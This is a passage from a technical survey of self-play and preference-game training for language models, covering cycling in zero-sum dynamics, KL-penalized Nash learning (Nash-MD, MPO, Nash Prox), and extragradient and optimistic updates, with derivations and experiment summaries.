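On the payoff $xy$ at $\eta = 0.1$, $x$ peaks as $y$ passes through zero, and $y$ peaks about 16 steps later, a quarter of a turn behind. The players' losses in current play do not show this lag, because in a zero-sum game one is always the negative of the other. On $xy$, the losses complete two swings for every turn. The lag appears if each player also plays a fixed opponent, such as an early checkpoint, because its score then depends only on its own strategy. An arms race can also produce lagging swings in current play, with the attacker's success rate rising after each discovery and falling after each repair. But in an arms race both players should improve throughout against fixed opponents, so those scores can distinguish it from cycling.

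A cross-play matrix, in which each saved policy meets each saved adversary, gives the clearest view. These are the policy's losses for some of the checkpoints from the multiplicative-weights run:

| | Adversary from round 5 | Adversary from round 14 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy from round 1** | 0.45 | −0.57 |
| **Policy from round 9** | −0.66 | 0.82 |
| **Policy from round 19** | 0.74 | −0.92 |

The losses change sign down each column, whereas steady progress would make them fall throughout. The round-19 policy does worse against the round-5 adversary than the untrained policy did. This failure appears only against the older adversary. Against the adversary of its own round, the last policy makes a small profit of 0.11 pennies, and its training curve would look fine. Forgetting can cause a similar failure, for instance if an old attack disappears from the training data and the policy loses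 its resistance to it. The losses here suggest a cycle because they reverse and then reverse back.

Changing the step size is a weaker test, because most gradient training, including an arms race, slows down when the learning rate falls. On the payoff $xy$, halving the step size doubles the number of steps in a turn. The growth of the swings is more informative. With simultaneous updates, halving the step size reduces this growth from 37% to 17% a turn, and switching to alternating updates removes it while the swings continue. Swings that respond this way to both changes are hard to explain as a succession of new attacks and repairs.

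If training is cycling, an average over one or more full cycles should be harder to exploit than the last iterate. If the model is instead improving steadily, the average should be easier to exploit, because it includes the weak early versions. A fair test is to train one new adversary against the final model and another, with equal effort, against a mixture that uses a randomly chosen saved checkpoint for each response. Averaging weights instead can help even when a model has no opponent, because it smooths out gradient noise. A small advantage from averaging weights over the last few hundred steps is therefore not a sign of cycling, but an advantage that appears only once the average spans a full cycle is.

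## Self-play on intransitive preferences and the effect of a KL penalty

A language model can serve as its own opponent. In a preference game, two policies answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The first policy's payoff is its chance of winning,

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big],$$

and the second policy receives one minus that amount. Subtracting a half from each payoff makes the game zero-sum. Both players choose from the same responses under the same rules, so the game has an equilibrium in which they play the same policy, and that policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Training then needs only one model, which plays against itself. Munos and colleagues call the search for this policy Nash learning from human feedback.

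### Three responses in a circle

Suppose three labelers rank responses A, B and C. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each labeler is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No scalar reward can represent this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time.

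With cyclic preferences, the policy that maximizes a learned reward is also sensitive to small changes in the mix of labelers. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of labelers, each of which cares about only one pair of responses, so the population's preferences again form a cycle. If one group's share rises from just below a third to just above it, the reward-maximizing policy switches from always giving one response to always giving another. When the shares change by a percentage point, the equilibrium probabilities stay within a percentage point of one third.

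Language models acting as judges do produce such circles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences over long answers, reports transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds a rate of 10.8% for Llama-3-8B on two public preference datasets. Some of this is noise, since a judge that flipped coins would choose C over A half the time after choosing A over B and B over C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds less intransitivity in a stronger judge than in a weaker one, which fits that explanation. The preference game uses probabilities, so noise in single judgments averages out. A circle also matters for training only if no single response beats every response in it.

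In plain self-play with multiplicative weights, a response's payoff is its chance of beating the current policy. For A this is $\frac12 + \frac16(\pi_B - \pi_C)$, and the payoffs for B and C follow the same pattern. When A is common, C does best and spreads. B then does best because it beats C, and A returns because it beats B. Near equilibrium, a full cycle takes about 65 rounds at $\eta = 1$.

The product $\pi_A \pi_B \pi_C$ shows that the policy can't converge. The win probabilities of the three responses against the policy always sum to $\frac32$, so the update multiplies the product by $e^{3\eta/2}$ and then normalization divides it by $Z^3$, where $Z = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)}$. Because the exponential is convex and the policy's average win probability against itself is $\frac12$, $Z \ge e^{\eta/2}$ and the product never rises. The product is largest at equilibrium,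 where the three probabilities are equal, so each round takes the policy further from equilibrium.

### How a penalty damps the circling

The payoff $xy$ shows the effect of a penalty in its simplest form. Give each player a cost for moving away from zero:

$$f(x,y) = xy + \tfrac{\tau}{2}(x^2 - y^2).$$

Simultaneous gradient steps are now

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)y_t + \eta x_t,$$

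and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = \big[(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2\big]\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The factor in brackets is below 1 exactly when $\eta < 2\tau/(1+\tau^2)$. The players spiral inward when $\eta$ is below this threshold and still spiral outward when it is above. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, one full turn takes about 62 steps and reduces the distance from equilibrium by 27%. Without the penalty, the same step size increased the distance by 37% per turn.

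Convergence is much slower when the penalty is weak. The best step size is $\tau/(1+\tau^2)$, which shrinks the squared distance by a factor of $1+\tau^2$ per step. Halving the distance then takes about 139 steps at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 13,900 at $\tau = 0.01$. Alternating updates are faster in this case. They multiply the distance by about $1-\eta\tau$ per step, so at $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$ they halve it in about 700 steps. Self-play with one shared model can't alternate updates, because both copies change at once.

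In a preference game, the KL penalty takes the place of the squared terms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each player's payoff falls with its own divergence and rises with its opponent's. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any $\tau > 0$. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) introduced magnetic mirror descent for such games. It is multiplicative weights with an extra pull toward a fixed policy, called the magnet. For any step size $\eta$ up to $\tau/L^2$, the last iterate's divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta\tau$ each step. Here $L$ measures how steeply the payoffs respond to the strategies, and the limit on the step size is again proportional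 to the penalty.

### The price of the penalty

On the payoff $xy$ the penalty was centered on the equilibrium, so it moved nothing. A reference policy will usually be somewhere else. The penalized equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi)/\tau},$$

which is the closed-form solution of RLHF with the chance of winning in place of the reward. The difference is that the chance of winning depends on $\pi$ itself, so the equation has to be solved numerically. Here are the solutions for the circle of three responses with a lopsided reference policy that gives A 11/18 of the time, B 6/18 and C 1/18. The last column is the win rate of the best possible opponent in the game without a penalty.

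| Penalty $\tau$ | A | B | C | Best opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 61.1% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 30.3% | 5.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.1 | 69.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 59.0% |
| 0.01 | 37.3% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 51.4% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

A moderate penalty gives a policy that is easier to beat than the reference it started from. At $\tau = 0.1$, the policy moves away from B, which loses to the common A, but the penalty limits the growth of C, so A's share increases. Weakening the penalty removes this bias along with the damping of the cycles. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for games with hidden information, likewise notes that the exploitability of magnetic mirror descent never reaches zero with a fixed magnet.

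The penalty also helps when the preferences have to be estimated from comparisons. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that plays the equilibrium of an estimated game, assuming that preferences take a particular form built from known features of each response. With a penalty, the policy's gap in the true penalized game is at most a constant times the squared estimation error. Without one, the paper's argument gives only a bound proportional to the error. The result holds for any strongly convex penalty, not only KL, but the constant grows as the penalty weakens.

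### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash-MD to reach the penalized equilibrium with the last iterate. Each step has three parts:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference by multiplying powers of their probabilities: $\pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Compute each response's chance of beating this mixture, $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})$.
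3. Update from the mixture: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\, e^{\eta \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t^{\mathrm{mix}})}$.

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalized game differs only in the second part, where the opponent is the current policy instead of the mixture. Computing the mixture requires no stored history because it depends only on the current policy and the reference.

The proof tracks the KL divergence $D_t$ from the penalized equilibrium to the current policy. Mixing in the reference multiplies $D_t$ by $1-\eta\tau$ and leaves some penalty terms. Because the opponent is the mixture, these terms combine with the game payoff into $\frac12$ minus the equilibrium policy's penalized win rate against the mixture. That quantity can't be positive, since an equilibrium policy never does worse than even. What remains is

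$$D_{t+1} \le (1-\eta_t\tau)\,D_t + 2\eta_t^2,$$

and with $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$ this gives $D_T \le 8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. According to Munos and colleagues, a related method based on ordinary mirror descent also converges, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference gives to any response. For a language model that number is astronomically small, so avoiding it is a real advantage.

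The theorem assumes a table with one entry per response and exact preference probabilities. The version for neural networks takes a single gradient step where the theorem requires a full optimization, and it sets the mixing weight separately from the penalty. Munos and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, training a T5X-L model for 10,000 steps against a learned preference model with $\tau = 0.008$. Even if the theorem applied, its bound after 10,000 steps would be 12.5, which would allow responses typical of the equilibrium to be about 270,000 times less likely under the trained model than under the equilibrium.

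A larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of trained models. The best Nash-MD model put a weight of 0.125 on the reference. It beat plain self-play 59.2% of the time and an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Small weights on the reference did better than either extreme, as the theory would suggest. But the same pattern would appear if the preferences had no cycles and the mixture were simply a better opponent to train against.

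### Moving the reference

A penalty can damp the circling without a permanent bias if its center moves. On the payoff $xy$, suppose that at every step the players solve a small game exactly, with a penalty on moving away from their current positions:

$$\min_x \max_y\; xy + \tfrac{1}{2s}(x - x_t)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2s}(y-y_t)^2.$$

The solution satisfies $x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1} = y_t + s\,x_{t+1}$, so each player responds to the other's new position. Squaring and adding gives

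$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = \frac{x_t^2+y_t^2}{1+s^2}.$$

In optimization, this is called the proximal point method. Each step divides the squared distance to the original game's equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, whereas an ordinary simultaneous step multiplies it by the same factor. The method therefore converges to that equilibrium, but every step requires solving a game.

Magnetic Preference Optimization, or MPO, applies this idea to preferences. Wang and colleagues solve the game with a KL penalty toward a reference, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. They prove that each exact solution has a smaller KL divergence from the original game's equilibrium than the one before. Here is the sequence for the three responses, with $\tau = 0.1$ throughout:

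| Times the reference has moved | A | B | C | KL divergence from equilibrium | Best opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 0.40 | 54.6% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0.27 | 59.0% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 12.4% | 34.0% | 0.17 | 56.9% |
| 3 | 34.1% | 17.1% | 48.8% | 0.09 | 52.8% |
| 4 | 24.4% | 26.7% | 48.9% | 0.05 | 54.1% |

The divergence falls every time, but the policy's worst matchup gets worse twice. A rising gap is therefore not evidence that a method has failed to converge.

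The MPO theorems treat policies as probability distributions and use exact preferences. Within each penalized game, magnetic mirror descent converges geometrically. For the sequence of games, Wang and colleagues prove convergence to the original equilibrium but give no rate. *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet. The MPO theorem is such a result, though for one-shot preference games and not for the sequential games that *NashDreamer* studies. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids the bias without moving the reference, by using optimistic updates, when some equilibrium gives every response positive probability.

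The convergence theorem requires both players to reach the penalized equilibrium, but the practical algorithm doesn't make them do so. To save memory, it uses one frozen copy of the model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces the copy only at the end of a round. Training within a round is therefore ordinary optimization against a fixed opponent. If the round runs to completion, it amounts to one step of multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1/\tau$, which spirals outward on the circle of three responses.

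Wang and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds with $\tau = 0.2$. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, with lower scores meaning safer responses. On one set of prompts, the score fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 after successive rounds, and GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the starting model in 51.8%, 69.9% and 79.5% of comparisons. With the same number of prompts but no self-play, the score fell only to −4.18 and the win rate reached only 30.1%, with 54.2% ties. In a second experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds, and its average on a set of general benchmarks rose from 33.16 to 33.95.

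These results show that replacing the opponent helps, but they would look much the same if the method eventually cycled. With $\tau = 0.2$, one cycle in the three-response example takes about 14 rounds, and the safety run lasted only three. Wang and colleagues also chose safety because it is a single, well-defined dimension. Preferences along a single dimension are close to a scalar reward, and with one best response the theory predicts convergence even for plain self-play. They also found that a fixed reference did worse than a moving one, which they take as confirmation of the theory. But a fixed reference also limits how far the model can move from its starting point, so it could do worse even in a problem that involves no game.

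### Self-play by policy gradient, and Nash Prox

The guarantees for Nash-MD and MPO concern probabilities, whereas training changes weights. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze the simplest method that does the latter. The model samples two responses to a prompt, a judge picks one, and a policy-gradient step raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a correction for the KL penalty. They show that this step has the same gradient, up to scaling and clipping, as Online IPO, which minimizes

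$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \frac{p - 1/2}{\tau}\right)^2$$

on responses freshly sampled from the current policy. Here $p$ is 1 if the judge prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise.

Their theorem covers policies with adjustable weights and preferences known only through sampled judgments. The last iterate converges to the penalized equilibrium under assumptions about how the weights produce probabilities, mainly that the gradient stays large whenever the policy is far from its best response. Convergence is geometric if the gradients are exact. If they are estimated from samples and the policy is a table of probabilities, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a more general class of policies, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$.

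The theorem also requires a strong enough penalty, $\tau m \ge G^2$, where $G$ bounds how fast the probabilities change with the weights and $m$ measures how reliably a large gap comes with a large gradient. The condition arises because the policy's opponent is a copy of itself. Each step that improves the policy also changes the best response, and if the penalty is weak, the best response can change faster than the policy approaches it. Tiapkin and colleagues write that they don't know whether the method needs the condition or only their proof does. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the constants in their appendix violate the condition for every $\tau$ up to 1. Their language-model runs tried values from 0.001 to 0.1.

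To see what happens below the threshold, they ran exact and sampled versions on rock-paper-scissors with $\tau = 0.01$ and the same lopsided reference policy as in the tables above. Online IPO followed a less steady path than Nash Prox or EGPO, an extragradient method. For all three methods, the gap sometimes rose during training. This is consistent with a stability limit but doesn't establish one, because a method's gap can grow temporarily even as it approaches equilibrium.

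Their remedy is the proximal point method. An outer loop adds a second KL penalty, of strength $\tau/s$, toward the result of the previous outer step. An inner loop runs self-play on this more strongly penalized game. Unlike MPO, the method keeps the original reference, so it removes the stability condition but not the bias. If the inner loop solves each game exactly, the KL divergence from the penalized equilibrium shrinks by at least a factor of $1 + s/2$ per outer step. A small $s$ makes the inner games easier to solve but requires more outer steps. For any $\tau$ up to 1, the combined method needs the same order of comparisons as plain self-play when the stability condition holds.

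Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the outer loop with a slowly updated copy of the model, whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. The penalty toward this copy is ten times the penalty toward the reference, which corresponds to $s = 0.1$. The update schedules that Tiapkin and colleagues tried amount to roughly 3 to 33 outer steps. If these steps were exact, the theorem would guarantee that the divergence shrinks by between 14% and 80%, depending on their number.

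For the language-model test, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on about 80,000 prompts, with a 2-billion-parameter model choosing between responses. A 27-billion-parameter model then judged responses to held-out prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. About 40% of its verdicts changed with the order, and they discarded those. In the remaining comparisons, Nash Prox beat Online IPO 56.3% of the time and Online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to fresh samples, 53.4% of the time (both ±1.7 points).

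The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stabilizing copy. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best Nash Prox run used a reference penalty of 0.001, against 0.01 for the other two methods. Nash Prox may have done better because its weaker penalty let it move further from the reference model. They also left out Nash-MD and EGPO, because the available implementations would have taken around a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

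### Convergence or final win rate

The direct evidence on convergence comes from small games, where researchers can calculate the gap. Tiapkin and colleagues trained a three-layer neural network on random games with 100 possible responses, repeating each run with 25 random seeds. Nash Prox reached the smallest gap. The gap of every other method sometimes rose during training, and Online DPO diverged. These games test the theory's central case because they have no consistent scalar reward, but the network is small and the preferences are known exactly.

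The language-model experiments mainly measure how good the final model is. In Munos and colleagues' results, a model trained only to beat the frozen starting model won 94.3% of its games against that model but just 14.8% against the RLHF baseline, so a high win rate against a fixed opponent does not show that a model is hard to beat. Their full table of win rates between 14 models is more informative, but it contains no cycle larger than the sampling error. The models in that test could nearly be ranked on a single scale, so the test provides little evidence about how Nash-MD handles intransitive preferences.

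Direct Nash Optimization has a similar problem. Each round samples responses from the current model, has a stronger model rate them alongside its own answer, and applies the DPO loss with the current model as the new reference. The exact version of the algorithm is again multiplicative weights, and its guarantee is for a random mixture of the models from all rounds. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that the practical version selects a single checkpoint, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. In their reimplementation, three rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3.1 8B against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was also the teacher and the judge. In a separate set of runs, leaving out the teacher's answers was among the changes that lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points,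 so part of the gain comes from imitating a stronger model rather than from approaching an equilibrium.

Comparing every pair of checkpoints from one run would be a better test of convergence. MPO's three rounds give four models, counting the starting one, so this would take only six comparisons. Even if the results formed a consistent ranking, they would rule out only a cycle short enough to fit into three rounds. Training a fresh opponent against each checkpoint would also show whether the lower bound on the gap is shrinking.

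## Optimistic, extragradient and momentum updates

A KL penalty damps the cycling but moves the equilibrium. The proximal point method avoids this shift, but it has to solve a new game at every step. Extragradient updates get nearly the same effect with one extra gradient per step, and optimistic updates do so by reusing a gradient the player has already computed. Neither needs a penalty, so in well-behaved games the last iterate converges to the original equilibrium. This does not establish how quickly they converge, or whether they also converge with the optimizers developers use.

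### Looking one step ahead

On the payoff $xy$, write $z = (x, y)$ and $F(z) = (y, -x)$, so that a simultaneous gradient step is $z - \eta F(z)$. An extragradient step makes this move only as a trial. It then goes back to the starting point and moves from there, using the gradient from the trial point:

$$z_{t+1/2} = z_t - \eta F(z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta F(z_{t+1/2}).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

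$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta^2)x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = (1-\eta^2)y_t + \eta x_t,$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4)(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The trial point is slightly further round the circle, so the gradient there points slightly inward. This makes the players spiral inward instead of outward for any $\eta$ below 1. At $\eta = 0.1$, each full turn around the equilibrium brings them 27% closer to it.

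These are the same updates that the penalized game produced with $\tau = \eta$, except that they pull toward the equilibrium, wherever it lies. The factor is very close to the proximal point method's $1/(1+\eta^2) = 1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4 - \eta^6 + \cdots$, so one trial step gives nearly all the benefit of solving the small game exactly.

The cost is a second gradient per step. The optimistic update avoids it by forecasting the next gradient from the last two:

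$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\big(2F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})\big).$$

The bracket equals $F(z_t) + [F(z_t) - F(z_{t-1})]$, the current gradient plus its latest change. On $xy$ this equals the gradient at the extrapolated point $2z_t - z_{t-1}$. The player computes one new gradient per step and stores only the previous one. After the first few steps, the squared distance shrinks by a factor of $\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\big)$ per step for $\eta$ up to 0.5. The update becomes unstable at $\eta$ of about 0.58, so its largest stable step is smaller than extragradient's.

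| Update on $xy$, $\eta = 0.1$ | Gradients per step | Squared distance multiplied by | Distance after 1,000 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.0100 | 145 times the start |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.9901 | 8% of the start |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.9899 | 0.6% of the start |

Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) trace the extragradient method to Korpelevich in 1976 and the optimistic method to Popov in 1980 in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*. Interest in both methods revived when researchers found that they could improve the training of generative adversarial networks for images.

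### Rates for the last iterate

Golowich and colleagues prove that averaging still improves extragradient's worst-case guarantee over smooth convex-concave games, even though the method converges geometrically on $xy$ without it. After $T$ steps, the average has a worst-case gap of order $1/T$, while the last iterate can do no better than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Cutting the guaranteed gap tenfold therefore takes ten times as many steps with averaging and a hundred times as many without.

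The payoff $\sigma xy$ shows where the difference comes from. When $\sigma$ is small, the players' choices hardly affect each other, and each step shrinks the squared distance to equilibrium only slightly, by a factor of $1 - \eta^2\sigma^2 + \eta^4\sigma^4$. With $\sigma = 1/(\eta\sqrt{T})$, the players have covered only about 39% of the way to equilibrium after $T$ steps, and the gap, which is proportional to $\sigma$ times the distance, is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. For the average, summing the updates shows that the gradients at the trial points add up to $(z_0 - z_T)/\eta$, so their average is of order $1/T$ for any $\sigma$.

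The worst-case game depends on the length of the run, and in any one game of this kind the last iterate eventually gets closer to the solution than the average does. On $xy$ itself, 10,000 extragradient steps at $\eta = 0.1$ leave the average of the trial points at about 0.1% of the starting distance and the last iterate at about $10^{-22}$ of it. A large game such as a language model's presumably contains both strong and weak interactions, and the weak ones would then determine when training is finished. The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues also covers only methods that apply the same rule at every step, because a method that could change its rule could average internally and avoid the bound.

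When the players choose probabilities, optimism also makes their average strategies converge faster. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of $\eta$ times (twice its latest payoff minus the one before). If the players have $m$ and $n$ options, their combined regret is at most $2(\ln m + \ln n) + 1$, however long they play. In matching pennies, this bound guarantees that the average's gap falls to 0.01 within 377 rounds, while the bound for plain multiplicative weights required 55,000. The strategies actually played converge at the same rate if each player plays its running average. For a language model, that means averaging policies, which has its own difficulties.

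### Why optimistic multiplicative weights can stall

For the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights, the best-known guarantee is due to Wei and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that it converges geometrically when the equilibrium is unique. Their rate depends on the game, though, and can be arbitrarily slow even when the number of options and the size of the payoffs are fixed. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, show that no better analysis can remove this dependence. Their counterexample has two options per player. These are the policy's losses, with $\delta$ a small positive number:

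| | Adversary plays 1 | Adversary plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy plays 1** | $\tfrac12 + \delta$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| **Policy plays 2** | 0 | 1 |

At $\delta = 0.01$, the policy's equilibrium is to play option 1 about 99% of the time, and the adversary's is close to an even split. Suppose both start with an even split. The adversary moves toward option 2, and the policy responds by moving toward option 1. Once the policy passes 99%, the adversary would do better with option 1, but by at most $\delta$ per round, so it takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to move back. Meanwhile, the policy's option 1 keeps outscoring its option 2, and the accumulated lead grows to the order of $1/\delta$.

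When the adversary reaches its equilibrium mix, the policy should start moving away from option 1. It doesn't, because its update depends on total past payoffs, and option 1's lead takes roughly another $1/\delta$ rounds to disappear. Meanwhile, the adversary keeps moving past equilibrium until the gap is again as large as a fixed constant. The loops eventually shrink, but halving $\delta$ doubles the length of this delay. In one simulation, the policy's probability of option 1 came within $e^{-50}$ of certainty, and tracking it required 1,000 digits of precision.

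Optimistic gradient descent-ascent on the probabilities avoids this problem. If a step would take a probability above 1, the method projects it back to 1 and discards the excess, so a few bad rounds are enough to lower it again. Its last iterate has a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, with constants that depend only polynomially on the number of options. Cai and colleagues call this discarding of excess forgetfulness. They suspect that it answers the old question of why, in poker solvers, a variant of regret matching that discards negative totals far outperforms the original despite similar regret guarantees.

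A language model can't use the forgetful method directly, because the projection needs the probability of every possible response. Its softmax layer turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, as multiplicative weights does. A KL penalty restores some forgetfulness by multiplying the accumulated scores by $1 - \eta\tau$ at each step. At $\eta = \tau = 0.1$, a payoff loses half its influence in 69 steps. This is a second reason to keep the penalty, which also damps the rotation.

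Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, measure the stall with the KL divergence from equilibrium, the quantity that never falls under plain multiplicative weights. With optimism and small enough steps, it falls in every round, by between $\eta^2/20$ and $5\eta^2/4$ times

$$\mathrm{Var}_p(Aq) + \mathrm{Var}_q(A^\top p),$$

where $A$ is the payoff matrix and $p$ and $q$ are the players' current mixes. Each term is the variance of a player's option payoffs, weighted by how often the player uses each option. A player that almost always picks the same option has almost no variance, so it gets almost no correction. In matching pennies, the sum is 0.46 when both players show heads 80% of the time and 0.008 when both show heads 99.9% of the time. The second pair is further from equilibrium and its divergence falls about 58 times more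 slowly.

Their guaranteed rate contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ now denotes the smallest probability in a unique interior equilibrium, and they construct games that match this dependence. The proof also requires a very small step size, at most about 0.002 in matching pennies.

Saving checkpoints helps in some cases. For games with two options per player, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that when both players start with equal probabilities on their options, the best pair of strategies among the first $T$ has a gap of at most order $\sqrt{\log T / T}$, even if the last pair is poor. But for any run length fixed in advance, they also find games and starting points very close to the boundary for which the gap stays above 1/6 throughout the run. Fine-tuning starts from a reference policy that gives most responses almost no probability, so the result for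 equal starting probabilities is less relevant.

### Extragradient on preferences

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, apply the look-ahead to the preference game with a KL penalty. Let $\theta$ hold the log-probabilities of all responses to a prompt, up to a constant, and let $P\pi$ list each response's chance of beating the policy $\pi$. EGPO computes

$$\theta_{t+1/2} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta P\pi_t,$$
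$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\,\theta_t + \eta\tau\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta P\pi_{t+1/2}.$$

The policy first takes a trial step against itself, then takes the real step against the trial policy. With exact payoffs, the bound on the last iterate's KL divergence from the penalized equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\eta\tau$ at each step. The method reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ in the original game in about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, ignoring logarithms, if the reference is uniform and the developer sets the penalty to $\tau = \varepsilon/(4\ln|\mathcal{Y}|)$ for $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible responses. For a gap of 0.1 among 1,000 responses, the penalty is 0.0036.

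However, the theorem limits the step size to $1/(\tau + 2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1)$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and $\tau = 0.1$, halving the bound takes about 13,900 steps. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so the permitted step is effectively zero. Larger steps may well work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

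In simulations with exact payoffs, EGPO converged geometrically as predicted. Its advantage was greatest at the weakest penalty, 0.01. With stronger penalties, plain mirror descent on the penalized game did about as well, presumably because the penalty had already damped most of the rotation.

For language models, Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safety prompts for 10 epochs with each of several methods. A second Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on public preference data, supplied the preferences during training and also judged the results. They kept the two checkpoints of each method that did best against the reference policy:

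| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Plain mirror descent | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD by policy gradient | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

Plain mirror descent is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of loss and mainly lacks the trial step. EGPO beat it in 56% to 58% of comparisons, though EGPO also computes two gradients per update. The implementation made a much larger difference. Nash-MD with this loss beat Nash-MD by policy gradient about 70% of the time, although both are meant to approximate the same idealized algorithm. The theorem has the algorithm draw pairs of responses uniformly from all possible ones, but Zhou and colleagues approximated this by sampling at a high temperature from the ten most likely tokens at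 each position.

The EGPO paper interprets the results as evidence of intransitive preferences, since MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat Nash-MD head to head. That pattern contradicts a Bradley-Terry score, but it isn't a cycle, because every result in the table fits a single ranking, from best to worst, of EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD and the reference. The experiment therefore shows that EGPO trains a good model under this judge, but provides little evidence about whether its look-ahead prevented cycling during training.

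### Converging without a penalty

Chen and colleagues drop the penalty and run optimistic multiplicative weights directly on the preferences. They prove that if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, the last iterate converges geometrically to an equilibrium of the original game after a burn-in period, even if the game has more than one equilibrium.

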